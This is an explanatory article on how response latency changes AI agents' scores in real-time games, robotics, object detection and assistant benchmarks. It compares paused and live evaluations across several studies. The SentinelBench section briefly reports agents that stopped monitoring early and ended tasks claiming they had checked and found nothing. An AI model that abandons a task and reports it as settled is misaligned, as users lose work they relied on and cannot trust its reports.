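**Equal money** means both agents can spend the same amount. In the experiments by Wang, Xue and colleagues, complete reasoning cost an estimated $4.44 per 1,000 questions on average. Answering from the question alone with Jev cost 1.7% as much, so one fully reasoned answer cost about the same as nearly 60 answers from Jev. Asking Jev the same question 60 times would be of little use in a paused multiple-choice test, but in a live game each answer could be a decision based on a new observation.

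Prices also reflect discounts, profit margins and how heavily a provider uses its servers, so a price cut can change the result of a comparison at equal spending even if the models stay the same. Price doesn't determine latency either, since two services can charge the same for an answer when one takes half a second and the other takes half a minute.

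## What changes when opponents and teammates also keep moving?

In a single-player game, latency affects the score only through the player's own late and missing actions. When several agents share a world, each agent's score also depends on how well the others keep up, because a slow opponent is easier to beat and a slow teammate is less help.

Wang and colleagues studied both effects in their shooting game, ROAR, which has four levels. In the single-agent level, one character collects coins while turrets shoot at it. In the cooperative level, a team of four does the same in an arena with four times the area. In the competitive level, four characters fight each other while a toxic zone closes in from the edges, and in the mixed level, two teams of two fight each other. In the two coin levels, the score is mostly the share of coins collected. In the two fighting levels, three quarters of the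 score comes from defeating opponents and the rest from surviving.

The models received an image and a text description of the game, and their reasoning modes were turned off, so the experiment doesn't test deliberating models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still took more than three seconds per answer.

### Level when paused, far apart when live

The coin levels have no rival players, so their scores are comparable across all the agents. Each score is an average over 20 runs, and in the cooperative level the same model controls all four characters:

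| Agent | Median latency (s) | Single, paused | Single, 250 ms | Single, 40 ms | Co-op, paused | Co-op, 250 ms | Co-op, 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.24 | **0.93** | 0.22 | 0.16 | **0.78** | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.86 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.46 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
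| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Rule-based bot | under 0.001 | 0.37 | **0.37** | **0.37** | 0.33 | **0.34** | **0.34** |

Gemini scores two and a half times as much as the bot in the paused single-agent game, but the bot easily beats it on both live clocks. The bot, GPT-5.4 and the two larger open models all score between 0.36 and 0.38 in the paused game. With a tick of 250 milliseconds, GPT-5.4 falls to 0.16, the two open models fall to 0.31 and the bot stays at 0.37. Since their paused scores are so close, these differences are roughly what one would expect from their latencies.

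The drop in score from the 250-millisecond tick to the 40-millisecond one is harder to interpret. Gemini can give about 92 answers in a five-minute episode on either clock, and each answer moves its character for a single tick. If the game runs at the same speed on both clocks, the character moves for about 23 seconds of the episode at the longer tick and for less than four seconds at the shorter one. Some of the lost points may therefore come from standing still between answers rather than from stale observations.

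Gemini's shots became less accurate too, hitting their targets 82% of the time with pauses, 61% at 250 milliseconds and 23% at 40 milliseconds. Its answers are about equally old in seconds on both live clocks, so age alone doesn't explain the second drop. A character aims by turning in small steps, at most one per tick, and a slow model gets few of them. Gemini also stopped dodging. Turrets that locked onto one of its characters hit it 31% of the time with pauses and 89% of the time at 40 milliseconds, slightly more often than they hit a player that moved at random.

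### Do teammates make delay more costly?

Wang and colleagues conclude that cooperation is particularly sensitive to delay, because an agent has to coordinate with its teammates while the world changes. The commercial models' results fit this explanation. At 250 milliseconds, Gemini kept 24% of its paused score alone and 17% in a team, while GPT-5.4 kept 42% and 23%.

The larger open models don't fit this pattern. Gemma 4 31B kept about four fifths of its score in both levels at 250 milliseconds, and a third in both at 40 milliseconds. Qwen 3.5 27B kept 52% of its score in a team at 40 milliseconds, compared with 42% alone. The cooperative level also has a larger arena and a higher coin target, and its agents can't send each other messages. A cleaner test would compare an agent playing alone with a team of four, using the same arena for both.

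Teammates alone don't make a game sensitive to delay. Wang and colleagues added their live clock to two existing cooperative tests, TeamCraft, where agents build structures in *Minecraft*, and TDW-Cook, a cooking simulation. When the paused game was replaced with the 40-millisecond clock, Gemini's success rate fell only from 0.45 to 0.40 in TeamCraft, where a half-built wall is still there three seconds later, and stayed at 0.55 in TDW-Cook. In the cooperative level of the shooting game, where a turret's target may be dead after three seconds, the rate fell from 0.70 to 0.05.

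### Gaining points without playing better

In the competitive level, every match has four different agents. Wang and colleagues ran every possible foursome from a pool of five models, with 20 matches for each foursome. They later did a similar experiment with open models, the rule-based bot and a random policy. These are the competitive scores:

| Pool | Agent | Paused | 250 ms | 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
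| Main experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Main experiment | GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Main experiment | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Main experiment | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Main experiment | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Open models | Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Open models | Gemma 4 31B | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Open models | Rule-based bot | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
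| Open models | Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Open models | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Open models | Random policy | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The weak agents' scores rise as the clock gets harder, but this doesn't mean they play better. The random policy chooses its actions in the same way on every clock, yet its score rises from 0.09 with pauses to 0.12 at 40 milliseconds. It never defeats an opponent, so all its points come from survival. Surviving a whole match is worth 0.25, so the policy lasted for 36% of the average match with pauses and 48% at 40 milliseconds. It survived longer because its opponents had become worse at killing it.

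The bot's competitive score rises for the same reason, from 0.25 to 0.31, while its single-agent score doesn't change. This moves it from well behind the two larger open models to ahead of them at 40 milliseconds. In the main experiment, Gemini comes first on every clock despite having the highest latency, because it faces no opponent that is both fast and competent. Gemini also leads at the mixed level, where its score falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and GPT-5.4's falls from 0.65 to 0.30.

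Competitive scores from the two pools are not comparable. With pauses, Gemma 4 E4B scores 0.07 in the first pool and 0.12 in the second, where its opponents are easier, although its coin scores are identical in both experiments. So Gemini's 0.54 and the bot's 0.31 at 40 milliseconds don't show which of them would win a match, and the coin levels suggest the bot might have a good chance.

Opponents whose play doesn't depend on the clock remove this ambiguity. In the delay experiment, Qwen 3.5 27B faced only copies of the rule-based bot. On the 250-millisecond clock, Qwen's competitive score fell from 0.38 without extra delay to 0.21 with one added second and 0.16 with three. The average number of opponents it defeated per match, across both fighting levels, fell from 0.63 to 0.08 and then to zero. The bots played equally well at every delay, so Qwen's own latency accounts for the decline.

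### Coordination that arrives too late

In Wang and colleagues' centralized control, a single model call takes in what all four characters see and returns an action for each. This helped Gemini's team when the game waited for the model's response, but the longer input and output raised its median latency from 3.2 to 4.9 seconds. Most of the benefit disappeared with a tick of 250 milliseconds, and little or none remained at 40 milliseconds.

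An agentic framework, which gives a model a memory and several rounds of reasoning before each action, had a similar effect on Gemini. It considerably improved the team's score in the paused game but raised median latency to 5.9 seconds. The gain was slight at 250 milliseconds, and at 40 milliseconds Gemini did better without the framework.

The same framework still helped the small Qwen 3.5 9B at 250 milliseconds. It raised the cooperative score from 0.06 to 0.13 with pauses and from zero to 0.05 live. It nearly doubled Qwen's latency too, but only from 97 to 186 milliseconds, so a typical answer still fitted within one tick. These scores are low, and their margins of error are wide.

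More information, like more reasoning, can slow a model's answers. When Gemini also received depth and sound, its average over the two coin levels rose from 0.86 to 0.90 with pauses but stayed at 0.18 live. Images helped in live play despite the delay they added. With text alone, Gemini answered in half the time but scored only 0.12 live.

### When latency uses up the match

Lin and colleagues found an even larger loss for a strong model when they charged models for their inference time. These are the paused scores, followed by the scores with latency, in a shooting game, a solo delivery game and a delivery game for two copies of the same model:

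| Model | MonsterShoot | SoloCraft | SharedFloor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.464 → 0.056 | 0.252 → 0.052 | 0.368 → 0.048 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.362 → 0.180 | 0.228 → 0.080 | 0.152 → 0.048 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.166 → 0.116 | 0.124 → 0.072 | 0.148 → 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.326 → 0.138 | 0.084 → 0.040 | 0.068 → 0.024 |

GPT-5.5's average score in MonsterShoot falls by 0.408, taking it from first place to last. It is the slowest of the four models, needing about 16 seconds of inference per answer in the benchmark's two-player tests, while the others need four to seven. Each average covers only five episodes, but this drop is many times larger than the variation between episodes.

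In the delivery games, a slow model mainly runs out of time. GPT-5.5 completes 43 actions per episode of SoloCraft when the game pauses while it thinks, and eight when the game keeps running. Its score per action hardly changes, from 0.0059 to 0.0065, so nearly all of the drop in its total score comes from acting less often. Riemer and colleagues would count this loss as inaction rather than delay.

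Lin and colleagues give the same explanation for SharedFloor, where it fits less well. GPT-5.5 again loses most of its actions, with the team's total falling from 84 to 14, and keeps about three quarters of its score per action. But GPT-5.4 keeps 55 of its 84 actions and still loses almost two thirds of its score, because each action earns half as much. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score per action also falls by more than half. Both players choose from the same list of orders, and one can complete an order while the other is still deciding to fetch the item for it. Late actions may therefore be less useful here than in the solo game, where no teammate changes the list. The scores are too low and the episodes too few to be sure.

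The result was different in MidlineClash, a duel in which two players race to deliver goods. With pauses, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.6 in all ten matches, some by margins such as 8–0 and 11–1. With latency, it won five, lost three and drew two, with scores such as 1–0 and 0–0. Each player completed about 18 actions instead of 42, and the average score per player fell from 0.121 to 0.016. With fewer actions, a better player has fewer chances to build a lead, so luck matters more.

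Lin and colleagues explain that "both sides pay the same delay", which narrows the margins without changing the ranking. This reasoning holds if the delays are equal, but in their timings GPT-5.5 took at least twice as long as Claude Opus 4.6, so the delays were equal only if the faster player had to wait for the slower one. If each player was delayed only by its own response time, the result is more impressive for GPT-5.5, which still won more matches than it lost. Either way, the results don't support a rule that the fastest player wins. GPT-5.4 was the fastest of the four models and had the lowest win rate as first player, at 7%, compared with 60% for GPT-5.5.

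### Trading accuracy for milliseconds

These comparisons mix models from different companies, which differ in much more than speed. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) varied speed within one family, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters at different levels of compression.

Compression here means storing a network's numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 makes a model faster with little loss of accuracy. Going to 4 makes it faster still but can make it fail completely. Kang and colleagues therefore measured how much each layer's output changed at 4 bits, then used 4 bits for the layers that changed least and 8 bits for the rest. They could finely adjust latency by changing the share of 4-bit layers.

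The models competed in *Street Fighter*, with 40 matches between each pair, and in simulated trading of Nvidia and Amazon shares, using recorded prices from 5 August 2024. When a trading opportunity appeared, the simulated exchange ranked the models by response time and gave the faster ones better prices. A model's result therefore depended on its rivals' latency as well as its own.

The best fighter was a model with 3 billion parameters and 30% of its layers at 4 bits, which answered in 195 milliseconds. The version with 7 billion parameters took 354 milliseconds and played worse. The fastest of the leading entries, with 1.5 billion parameters, answered in 142 milliseconds but did worse still. Its extra speed helped little because the game accepts only about one action every 200 milliseconds.

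In trading, a larger model did best. It had 14 billion parameters, answered in 713 milliseconds and made a simulated profit of 26.5% in the day. The models with 7 billion parameters answered faster, in 386 to 619 milliseconds, but all lost money. A faster trade can get a better price, but that doesn't make up for a wrong decision.

Both contests show a peak when the share of 4-bit layers varies. The fighting results are wins against the 16-bit version of the same model:

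| Layers at 4 bits | Trading, 14B: latency | Trading, 14B: daily return | Fighting, 3B: latency | Fighting, 3B: wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | **26.5%** | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | not given | not given | 200 ms | **80.0%** |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0.0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0.0% | 153 ms | 0.0% |

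Performance clearly collapses past the peak, but the peak's exact position is uncertain. In 40 matches, the difference between 72.5% and 80% is three wins, which could easily be luck. The trading results come from two stocks on a single day, when markets around the world were falling sharply. Oddly, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 12.9% at 8 bits but only 7.3% with a few layers at 4 bits, although that change made it just 8 milliseconds faster and presumably no more accurate. The trading test also uses recorded prices, which don't react to the models' trades as prices in a real market would.

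*StreamDecisionBench* (2026) found the same trade-off in newer models that had to update their decisions as a stream of text changed. Turning off reasoning made Luna 1.13 seconds faster and Terra 0.77 seconds faster. Terra still got 81.9% of its decisions right without time limits, and its score on the stream rose to 55.5%. Despite its larger speedup, Luna's accuracy without time limits dropped by 46.4 percentage points, and its score on the stream fell to 30.9%. Jev was still about three points ahead of Terra.

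### Slowing the fast side

Another way to deal with unequal speeds is to slow down the faster player. Designers of game-playing programs did this in matches against humans well before language models played such games. The programs were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning and could act much faster than a person.

In matches that DeepMind presented in January 2019, its program AlphaStar beat two professional players of the strategy game *StarCraft II*, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either player, and took about 350 milliseconds to respond to what it observed. DeepMind had capped the program at 600 actions per minute over any five seconds, with lower caps over longer periods.

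Many players thought these matches were still unfair. A cap of 600 actions per minute, applied over five seconds, allows 50 actions, and AlphaStar could use most of them in a single second of a battle. A human's average includes many redundant clicks, while nearly all of AlphaStar's actions were purposeful and precise. AlphaStar could also see all the visible parts of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. A version that used a camera lost a live game to MaNa that month, but one game is weak evidence of how much the camera mattered.

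DeepMind tightened the rules for the version it described in *Nature* in October 2019. AlphaStar had to use a camera and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting duplicates, though one action could combine selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, which the game's own counter might record as three actions. About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. AlphaStar also had to choose in advance when it would next observe the game, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be late to detect a surprise attack. TLO had advised on the limits and considered them fair. Under these rules, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

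OpenAI Five controlled a team of five characters in *Dota 2*, a battle game that runs at 30 frames per second. It chose an action on every fourth frame, which limited each character to 7.5 actions a second. In the summer of 2018, OpenAI raised the program's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds and reported no visible change in how it played. The company attributed the program's strength to teamwork rather than reflexes. In April 2019, the program beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

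The dispute was again about advantages that the reaction-time limit did not remove. OpenAI Five read positions and health values directly from the game rather than from a screen, and all five of its characters could respond to an attack together. A reaction time of 200 milliseconds is also less human than it sounds. Human simple reaction time, the time taken to respond to an expected signal, is about 250 milliseconds, but a player in the middle of a battle also has to notice the attack among many other events and choose a response.

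Whether the limits were fair depends on the purpose of the match. If the aim is to show that a program has better strategy than a human with the same physical abilities, the limits are too weak, because the program keeps its advantages in precision and undivided attention. If the aim is to find out which player wins the game as it stands, there is no reason to slow the program. The limits removed one large advantage and made the victories more informative, but the results still didn't depend on decision quality alone.

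### Judging an agent at the wrong speed

Slowing a program down can make a test misleading, because the best way to play depends on how fast the player can act. In a strategy game, a fast player can win battles by steering every soldier individually. A slow player does better to build defenses that fire without orders and to invest in its economy. If an evaluator makes an agent that learned to play fast act ten times less often, it will probably keep trying to steer its soldiers and lose. The result then underestimates how well a slow agent could play. A chess engine that has to start without its queen has a similar disadvantage, because its designers tuned it for ordinary positions.

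This objection applies less to AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which trained under speed limits, than to evaluations that take an existing model and change only the game's speed. The fairest comparison would be to train agents across a range of speeds, including the test speeds, in a game simple enough for many training runs, and compare their scores at each speed.

A reasoning model might not need such training if it can work out that it is slow and change its strategy. It would need some information about its delay, but Wang and colleagues didn't include any in their prompt. Their results therefore can't show whether Gemini would have chosen a more patient strategy if it had known about the delay.

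One experiment tested whether skills learned at one speed carry over to another. The small Gemma 4 E4B was trained by reinforcement learning for 30,000 steps on the paused single-agent level, then run on all three clocks. Its paused score rose from 0.06 to 0.17. On the live clocks, where the untrained model had scored zero, it reached 0.14 at 250 milliseconds and 0.08 at 40 milliseconds, with almost the same latency as before training. Practice in the paused game clearly helped in the running one. But without a second copy trained at 40 milliseconds, we can't tell how much of the drop from 0.17 to 0.08 delay made unavoidable and how much came from practicing at the wrong speed.

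## Does the same problem arise outside games?

Game designers choose how fast their games run, so a result like GPT-6.1-sol's sharp drop in performance in real time could be an artifact of an arbitrary speed. In driving, robotics and office work, the speed depends on the task itself. Researchers in these areas have also tested systems with latency counted and with it ignored, at time scales from a thirtieth of a second to 40 minutes.

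### Boxes around moving cars

An object detector is a network that draws boxes around the cars, people and traffic lights in an image. The usual test compares its boxes with the correct ones for the same image, however long the network took. This amounts to a paused evaluation. Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020), in *Towards Streaming Perception*, proposed "streaming accuracy" instead, which compares the latest available output with the world as it is now. For a frame at time $t_i$ with correct boxes $y_i$, the score depends on the pair

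$$\left(y_i,\ \hat{y}_{\varphi(t_i)}\right),$$

where $\varphi(t_i)$ is the number of the last output that the detector finished before $t_i$. Old boxes stay in use until new ones replace them, just as some games repeat the last action.

Li and colleagues tested detectors on street videos running at 30 frames a second and scored them by average precision, a standard measure from 0 to 100. The most accurate detector, Hybrid Task Cascade, scored 38.0 in the usual test and 6.2 in the streaming test. It took 700 milliseconds to process an image, during which 21 frames passed, and each set of boxes was then used for another 21 frames until the next set was ready. A small detector that kept up with the video by working on heavily shrunken images scored 6.0. The best single detector, Mask R-CNN at half resolution, scored 12.0, although it took 57 milliseconds per image and so could not process every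 frame.

The slow detector lost so much because its boxes were out of date by the time it produced them. The test counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box enough. At the loosest standard threshold, the overlap must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose a car is 100 pixels wide and moves sideways by 10 pixels per frame, at 30 frames per second. An old box fails once the car has moved 33 pixels, after about 110 milliseconds. The box for a smaller object moving at the same speed fails sooner. In the streaming test, Hybrid Task Cascade kept about a seventh of its score on large objects and a twentieth on small ones.

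Much of this motion is predictable. Better timing of the detector's runs had given Li and colleagues a best score of 13.0, and adding a simple forecast of where each box would be by the next frame raised it to 16.7. A slower, more accurate detector then became the best choice and raised the score to 17.8. Even with unlimited simulated processors, the score reached only 20.3.

*StreamYOLO* (2022) points out that accurate detectors could by then finish within one frame, so making them faster no longer helped. Their output was always exactly one frame late, as in Ramstedt and Pal's live scheme, and the remaining task was to predict the next frame.

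The video is a recording, so a late box can't affect what happens next. The drop from 38.0 to 6.2 therefore comes only from stale observations, whereas a late turn in Snake also affects the rest of the game. Streaming accuracy doesn't measure how braking late changes what a car observes next.

### Robot arms and moving plates

Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. Common tests place them in scenes where nothing moves unless the robot moves it. A slow model finishes later there but succeeds about as often, so pausing the simulator makes little difference to the success rate.

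Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VLALagBench*, set the objects in motion. (They are a different group from the designers of Real-Time Reasoning Gym.) A plate, a basket or a cabinet travels around a closed path at constant speed while a simulated arm tries to put something on it, take something off it or open its drawer. The simulator adds a chosen latency to each model response. During this time the arm holds still and the target keeps moving. Each success rate comes from 200 attempts. These are results for π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence:

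| Task | Target speed | Latency | Success without latency | Success with latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop a package into a basket | 1 mm/s | 250 ms | 93.0% | 91.0% |
| Set a bowl on a plate | 1 mm/s | 250 ms | 93.5% | 94.5% |
| Set a bowl on a plate | 100 mm/s | 100 ms | 71.5% | 40.5% |
| Pick a bowl off a cabinet | 100 mm/s | 100 ms | 86.5% | 74.0% |

A delay of 0.25 seconds has almost no effect on success when the target barely moves, but a delay of 0.1 seconds nearly halves success when the plate moves at 100 millimeters a second. The bowl must land within 3 centimeters of the plate's center, and the plate covers that distance in 0.3 seconds. The basket's opening is 12 centimeters wide, so the arm can rely on older observations. But the arm has to keep pace with the basket, and it falls behind whenever it stops to wait for the model. At 200 milliseconds of latency, these stops reduced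 the arm's average approach speed by 34%.

Latency has roughly the same effect as a faster target. Wen, Xu and colleagues estimate the success rate at speed $v$ by looking up the rate without latency at a higher speed $\lambda v$, where

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar{s} - \bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average action age, $\bar{s}_0$ is its value without latency, and $I/H$ is the number of steps the arm waits for each step it moves. The constants $a$ and $b$ measure how sensitive a model is to old observations and to pauses on a given task. Without latency, the average age is 100 milliseconds, because the arm carries out five actions from each image. Adding 100 milliseconds of latency doubles the age and makes the arm wait two steps for every five it moves. For π0.5 and the plate, the fitted constants are 0.33 and 0.32, so $\lambda = 1 + 0.33 + 0.32 \times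 0.4 \approx 1.46$. The delay is about as harmful as making the plate move 46% faster, or the bowl 26% faster in the task of picking it up. The method predicted π0.5's success at latencies left out of the fit with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. It worked less well for GR00T N1.7, a model from NVIDIA that often failed when the target merely started in an unfamiliar place.

The ranking of models also changes with the speed of the target. With a nearly still basket and no latency, π0.5 succeeded in 93% of attempts and MolmoAct2, another robot model, in 83%. When the basket moved at 100 millimeters a second with 200 milliseconds of latency, MolmoAct2 led by 57.0% to 48.5%. Both models had the same latency in this test, so the reversal reflects how well each handles a target that moves during the delay, rather than a difference in their speed.

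Moving targets cause failures even when a model responds instantly. With no latency and targets moving at 200 millimeters a second, π0.5 succeeded in only 5% to 46% of attempts, depending on the task. It learned from demonstrations with still objects, and the robot hand it controls moves at nearly the same speed however fast the target moves. The targets' paths are regular enough that a model trained to aim ahead of them might avoid some of these failures.

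Tests on a real robot arm gave similar results, though each setting had only five attempts. MolmoAct2 succeeded in every attempt at latencies up to 467 milliseconds when the objects were still. When a small bag moved at 20 millimeters a second, it grasped the bag and put it in a bowl in three of five attempts at a latency of 267 milliseconds and in none at 467 milliseconds.

Latency can be much longer without doing harm. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a test of GR00T N1.7 on ALOHA, a two-armed robot platform, with added delays of up to two seconds. The robot succeeded in at least nine of ten attempts at every delay. This is expected if nothing on the table moves during the wait, but ten attempts per delay could also miss a modest decline.

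Studies differ in how they count the time a robot spends waiting. Wen, Xu and colleagues extend the deadline by the number of waiting steps, so a slow model gets as many moves as a fast one. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), which measured 150 milliseconds per response for π0.5, includes the waiting steps in the total time. A slow model that eventually succeeds is not penalized under the first rule but takes longer under the second.

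### An assistant that misses its appointments

Meta's Gaia2, which runs on a platform called ARE, tests language models as phone assistants with twelve simulated apps, including messages, email, calendar and cabs. Friends reply and products come into stock while the assistant works. *ARE* (2025) contrasts this with VendingBench, a simulated vending business in which time advances only when the agent acts and customers' purchases arrive in a batch each morning.

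*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several kinds of task, one of which depends on timing. For example, the user asks the assistant to message some colleagues and to order a cab if nobody has replied after three minutes. The assistant may act up to five seconds before the due moment or up to 25 seconds after it. Gaia2 uses latency injection, which keeps server outages and rate limits from counting against a model.

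The scores are percentages of tasks solved, averaged over three runs:

| Model | Carrying out instructions | Searching for facts | Timed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | **69.2** | **79.6** | 0.0 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7 | 64.2 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9 | 26.2 | 5.2 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 59.8 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, thinking on | 62.1 | 60.6 | **8.5** |
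| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2 | 57.7 | 7.3 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 17.5 | 5.8 |

More reasoning raises GPT-5's score in the first two columns and lowers it in the third. GPT-4o has the lowest scores in the table on the ordinary tasks, but it outscores high-reasoning GPT-5 on the timed ones.

To measure how much of this was due to latency, Froger and colleagues reran the timed tasks, counting every response as instantaneous. GPT-5 with high reasoning rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet from 8.1% to 26.7%. Removing latency therefore put GPT-5 ahead of Claude, the same reversal as in RealtimeBench but on tasks that allow 25 seconds of lateness. These models are from 2025 and newer ones may well be faster, but the comparison shows that the problem isn't limited to games that require quick reactions.

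Reasoning doesn't always lower scores on the timed tasks. Claude did equally well with thinking on or off, possibly because with thinking on it wrote more at each step but took fewer steps. Latency doesn't explain every failure either, since GPT-5 failed about two thirds of the tasks even with instantaneous responses. Some of the tasks call for several actions at nearly the same moment, which the harness can't fully support because it runs tool calls one at a time.

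Time also passes in the other Gaia2 tasks, but GPT-5's slowness did little visible harm there. GPT-5 had the highest search score of the models tested. The answer to a search question such as "Which city do most of my friends live in?" stays the same while the model works it out.

### When the agent can't leave the page alone

Agents fail some tasks because they do too much. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can watch a simulated website and respond when something happens, such as a share price reaching $500 or a job advertisement mentioning a particular skill. The benchmark, from Microsoft Research and the University of Florida, has 100 tasks on ten websites. Each task lasts up to ten minutes, and a setting can extend this to 40. In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent succeeds only if it is still watching at the end.

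The same model, GPT-5.4, worked with two tools for waiting. A "sleep" tool pauses the agent for as many seconds as the agent chooses. A "wait for" tool takes a description of the event, checks the page every second and calls the model only when the page has changed.

| Task length | Tool | Success | Median cost per task | Median reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 minutes | wait for | 75% | $0.23 | 51.7 s |
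| Up to 10 minutes | sleep | 68% | $1.17 | 42.3 s |
| Up to 40 minutes | wait for | 69% | $0.48 | 54.8 s |
| Up to 40 minutes | sleep | 56% | $4.65 | 38.9 s |

Microsoft Research's *Tell me when* says that "current agents aren't built for patience". With the sleep tool, agents often slept for only five or ten seconds at a time, or not at all. Each look at the page lengthened the record that the model had to reread. Sometimes the model then gave up, ending the task with a message that it had checked the chats and found nothing. In the 40-minute tasks, most failures with this tool happened because the agent stopped before the event.

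The frequent checks made the agent react about 10 to 16 seconds sooner, but this didn't improve its score, because an agent can report the event at any time before the task ends. The difference in cost is far too large to be due to chance, but the seven-point difference in success on the shorter tasks could be, with only one score from 100 tasks. The waiting tool did worse on tasks where the agent has to do something, such as opening each conversation to look for a file. GPT-5.4 solved 50% of these with the waiting tool and 60% with the sleep tool.

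A turn-based version of these tasks would hide the problem, because the website would change only when the agent acted. Every needless check would bring the event closer, so the impatient agent would finish first.

### Decision time and how long an action stays right

What these cases have in common is a ratio between two times: how long the agent takes to decide, $L$, and how long the right action stays the same, $\tau$. Suppose that the right action changes at random, on average once every $\tau$ seconds. The chance that it is still right after a delay of $L$ is then $e^{-L/\tau}$, the continuous version of the $s^5$ in the earlier worked example. If a slow agent chooses correctly with probability $q_s$ and an instant one with probability $q_f$, the slow agent wins a single decision when

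$$\frac{L}{\tau} < \ln\frac{q_s}{q_f}.$$

For the accuracies in that example, 95% and 60%, the limit is 0.46. It applies to the ratio of the model's delay to the time the right action stays the same. Even a model that takes a minute can beat a fast policy if the right action stays the same for an hour, while a model that takes a tenth of a second can lose if the right action changes after a twentieth of a second.

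The cases can be placed on this scale, with rough values of $\tau$:

| Case | Decision time | How long the right action lasts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol in Snake, if every move matters | 14 s | 0.67 s | 21 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade and the invented car | 0.70 s | 0.11 s | 6 |
| Mask R-CNN and the same car | 0.057 s | 0.11 s | 0.5 |
| Robot and plate at 100 mm/s | 0.10 s | 0.30 s | 0.3 |
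| GPT-5.4 in 40-minute monitoring | 39–55 s | about 20 min | under 0.05 |
| Robot and plate at 1 mm/s | 0.25 s | 30 s | under 0.01 |

For monitoring, the decision time is the agent's whole reaction time, and an average of 20 minutes remains after the event. Gaia2's tasks cover much of the range of ratios. A search question has a ratio close to zero because its answer doesn't change. A timed action stays correct for 25 seconds after it is due. GPT-5 with high reasoning scored zero on these tasks, which suggests that it usually took longer than that to finish. In the simulated share trading, the ratio also depended on the rivals' speed.

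The ratio is only a rough guide. For the plate at 100 millimeters a second, the formula gives a drop in success from 71.5% to about 51%, but the measured rate was 40.5%. The arm also lost time by standing still, and ordinary errors had already used up part of its 3-centimeter margin. Prediction can make delay less harmful than the ratio suggests. A detector that forecasts a car's motion can give a correct box long after the old one has gone out of date, so the relevant time is how far ahead the agent can foresee the right action.

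Neither robotics nor office work is uniformly real-time or turn-based. The same robot with the same model has a ratio of 0.3 when the plate moves quickly and under 0.01 when it barely moves, and Gaia2's tasks differ just as widely. Pausing the world while the agent thinks is harmless when the ratio is far below one for every decision that affects the score, as when an arm sorts objects on a still table or an assistant looks up a fact. Pausing also does little harm in monitoring, as long as the clock keeps running while the agent waits. It changes the result when a plate moves several centimeters during one response or a cab has to be ordered within 25 seconds.

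## Can a slow model help without making the world wait?

GPT-6.1-sol scored low on RealtimeBench when the games ran live but played well when they paused, so it can find good moves. A different way of running the model live might make better use of the same reasoning. Researchers have tried running a fast model beside the slow one, doing the slow reasoning between games, computing the next movements during the current ones, and training a model with the clock running.

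### A fast model that reads unfinished reasoning

Wen and colleagues call their combined system AgileThinker. It runs the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and the faster DeepSeek V3 in parallel:

1. R1 starts reasoning about the current board and continues across as many ticks as it needs.
2. Near the end of each tick, V3 receives the newest board and everything R1 has written so far, even if R1 is in the middle of an argument.
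3. V3 picks one move, which takes effect at the next update.

V3 is prompted to treat R1's text as a "strategic reference, not a mandatory instruction", because it may describe an older board. In the Snake game where V3 alone trapped itself by chasing the nearest apple, R1 was still working on a board from two steps earlier, but it had already found that the nearest apple led to a collision. That warning still applied to the current board, and V3 headed for a safer apple when given R1's text.

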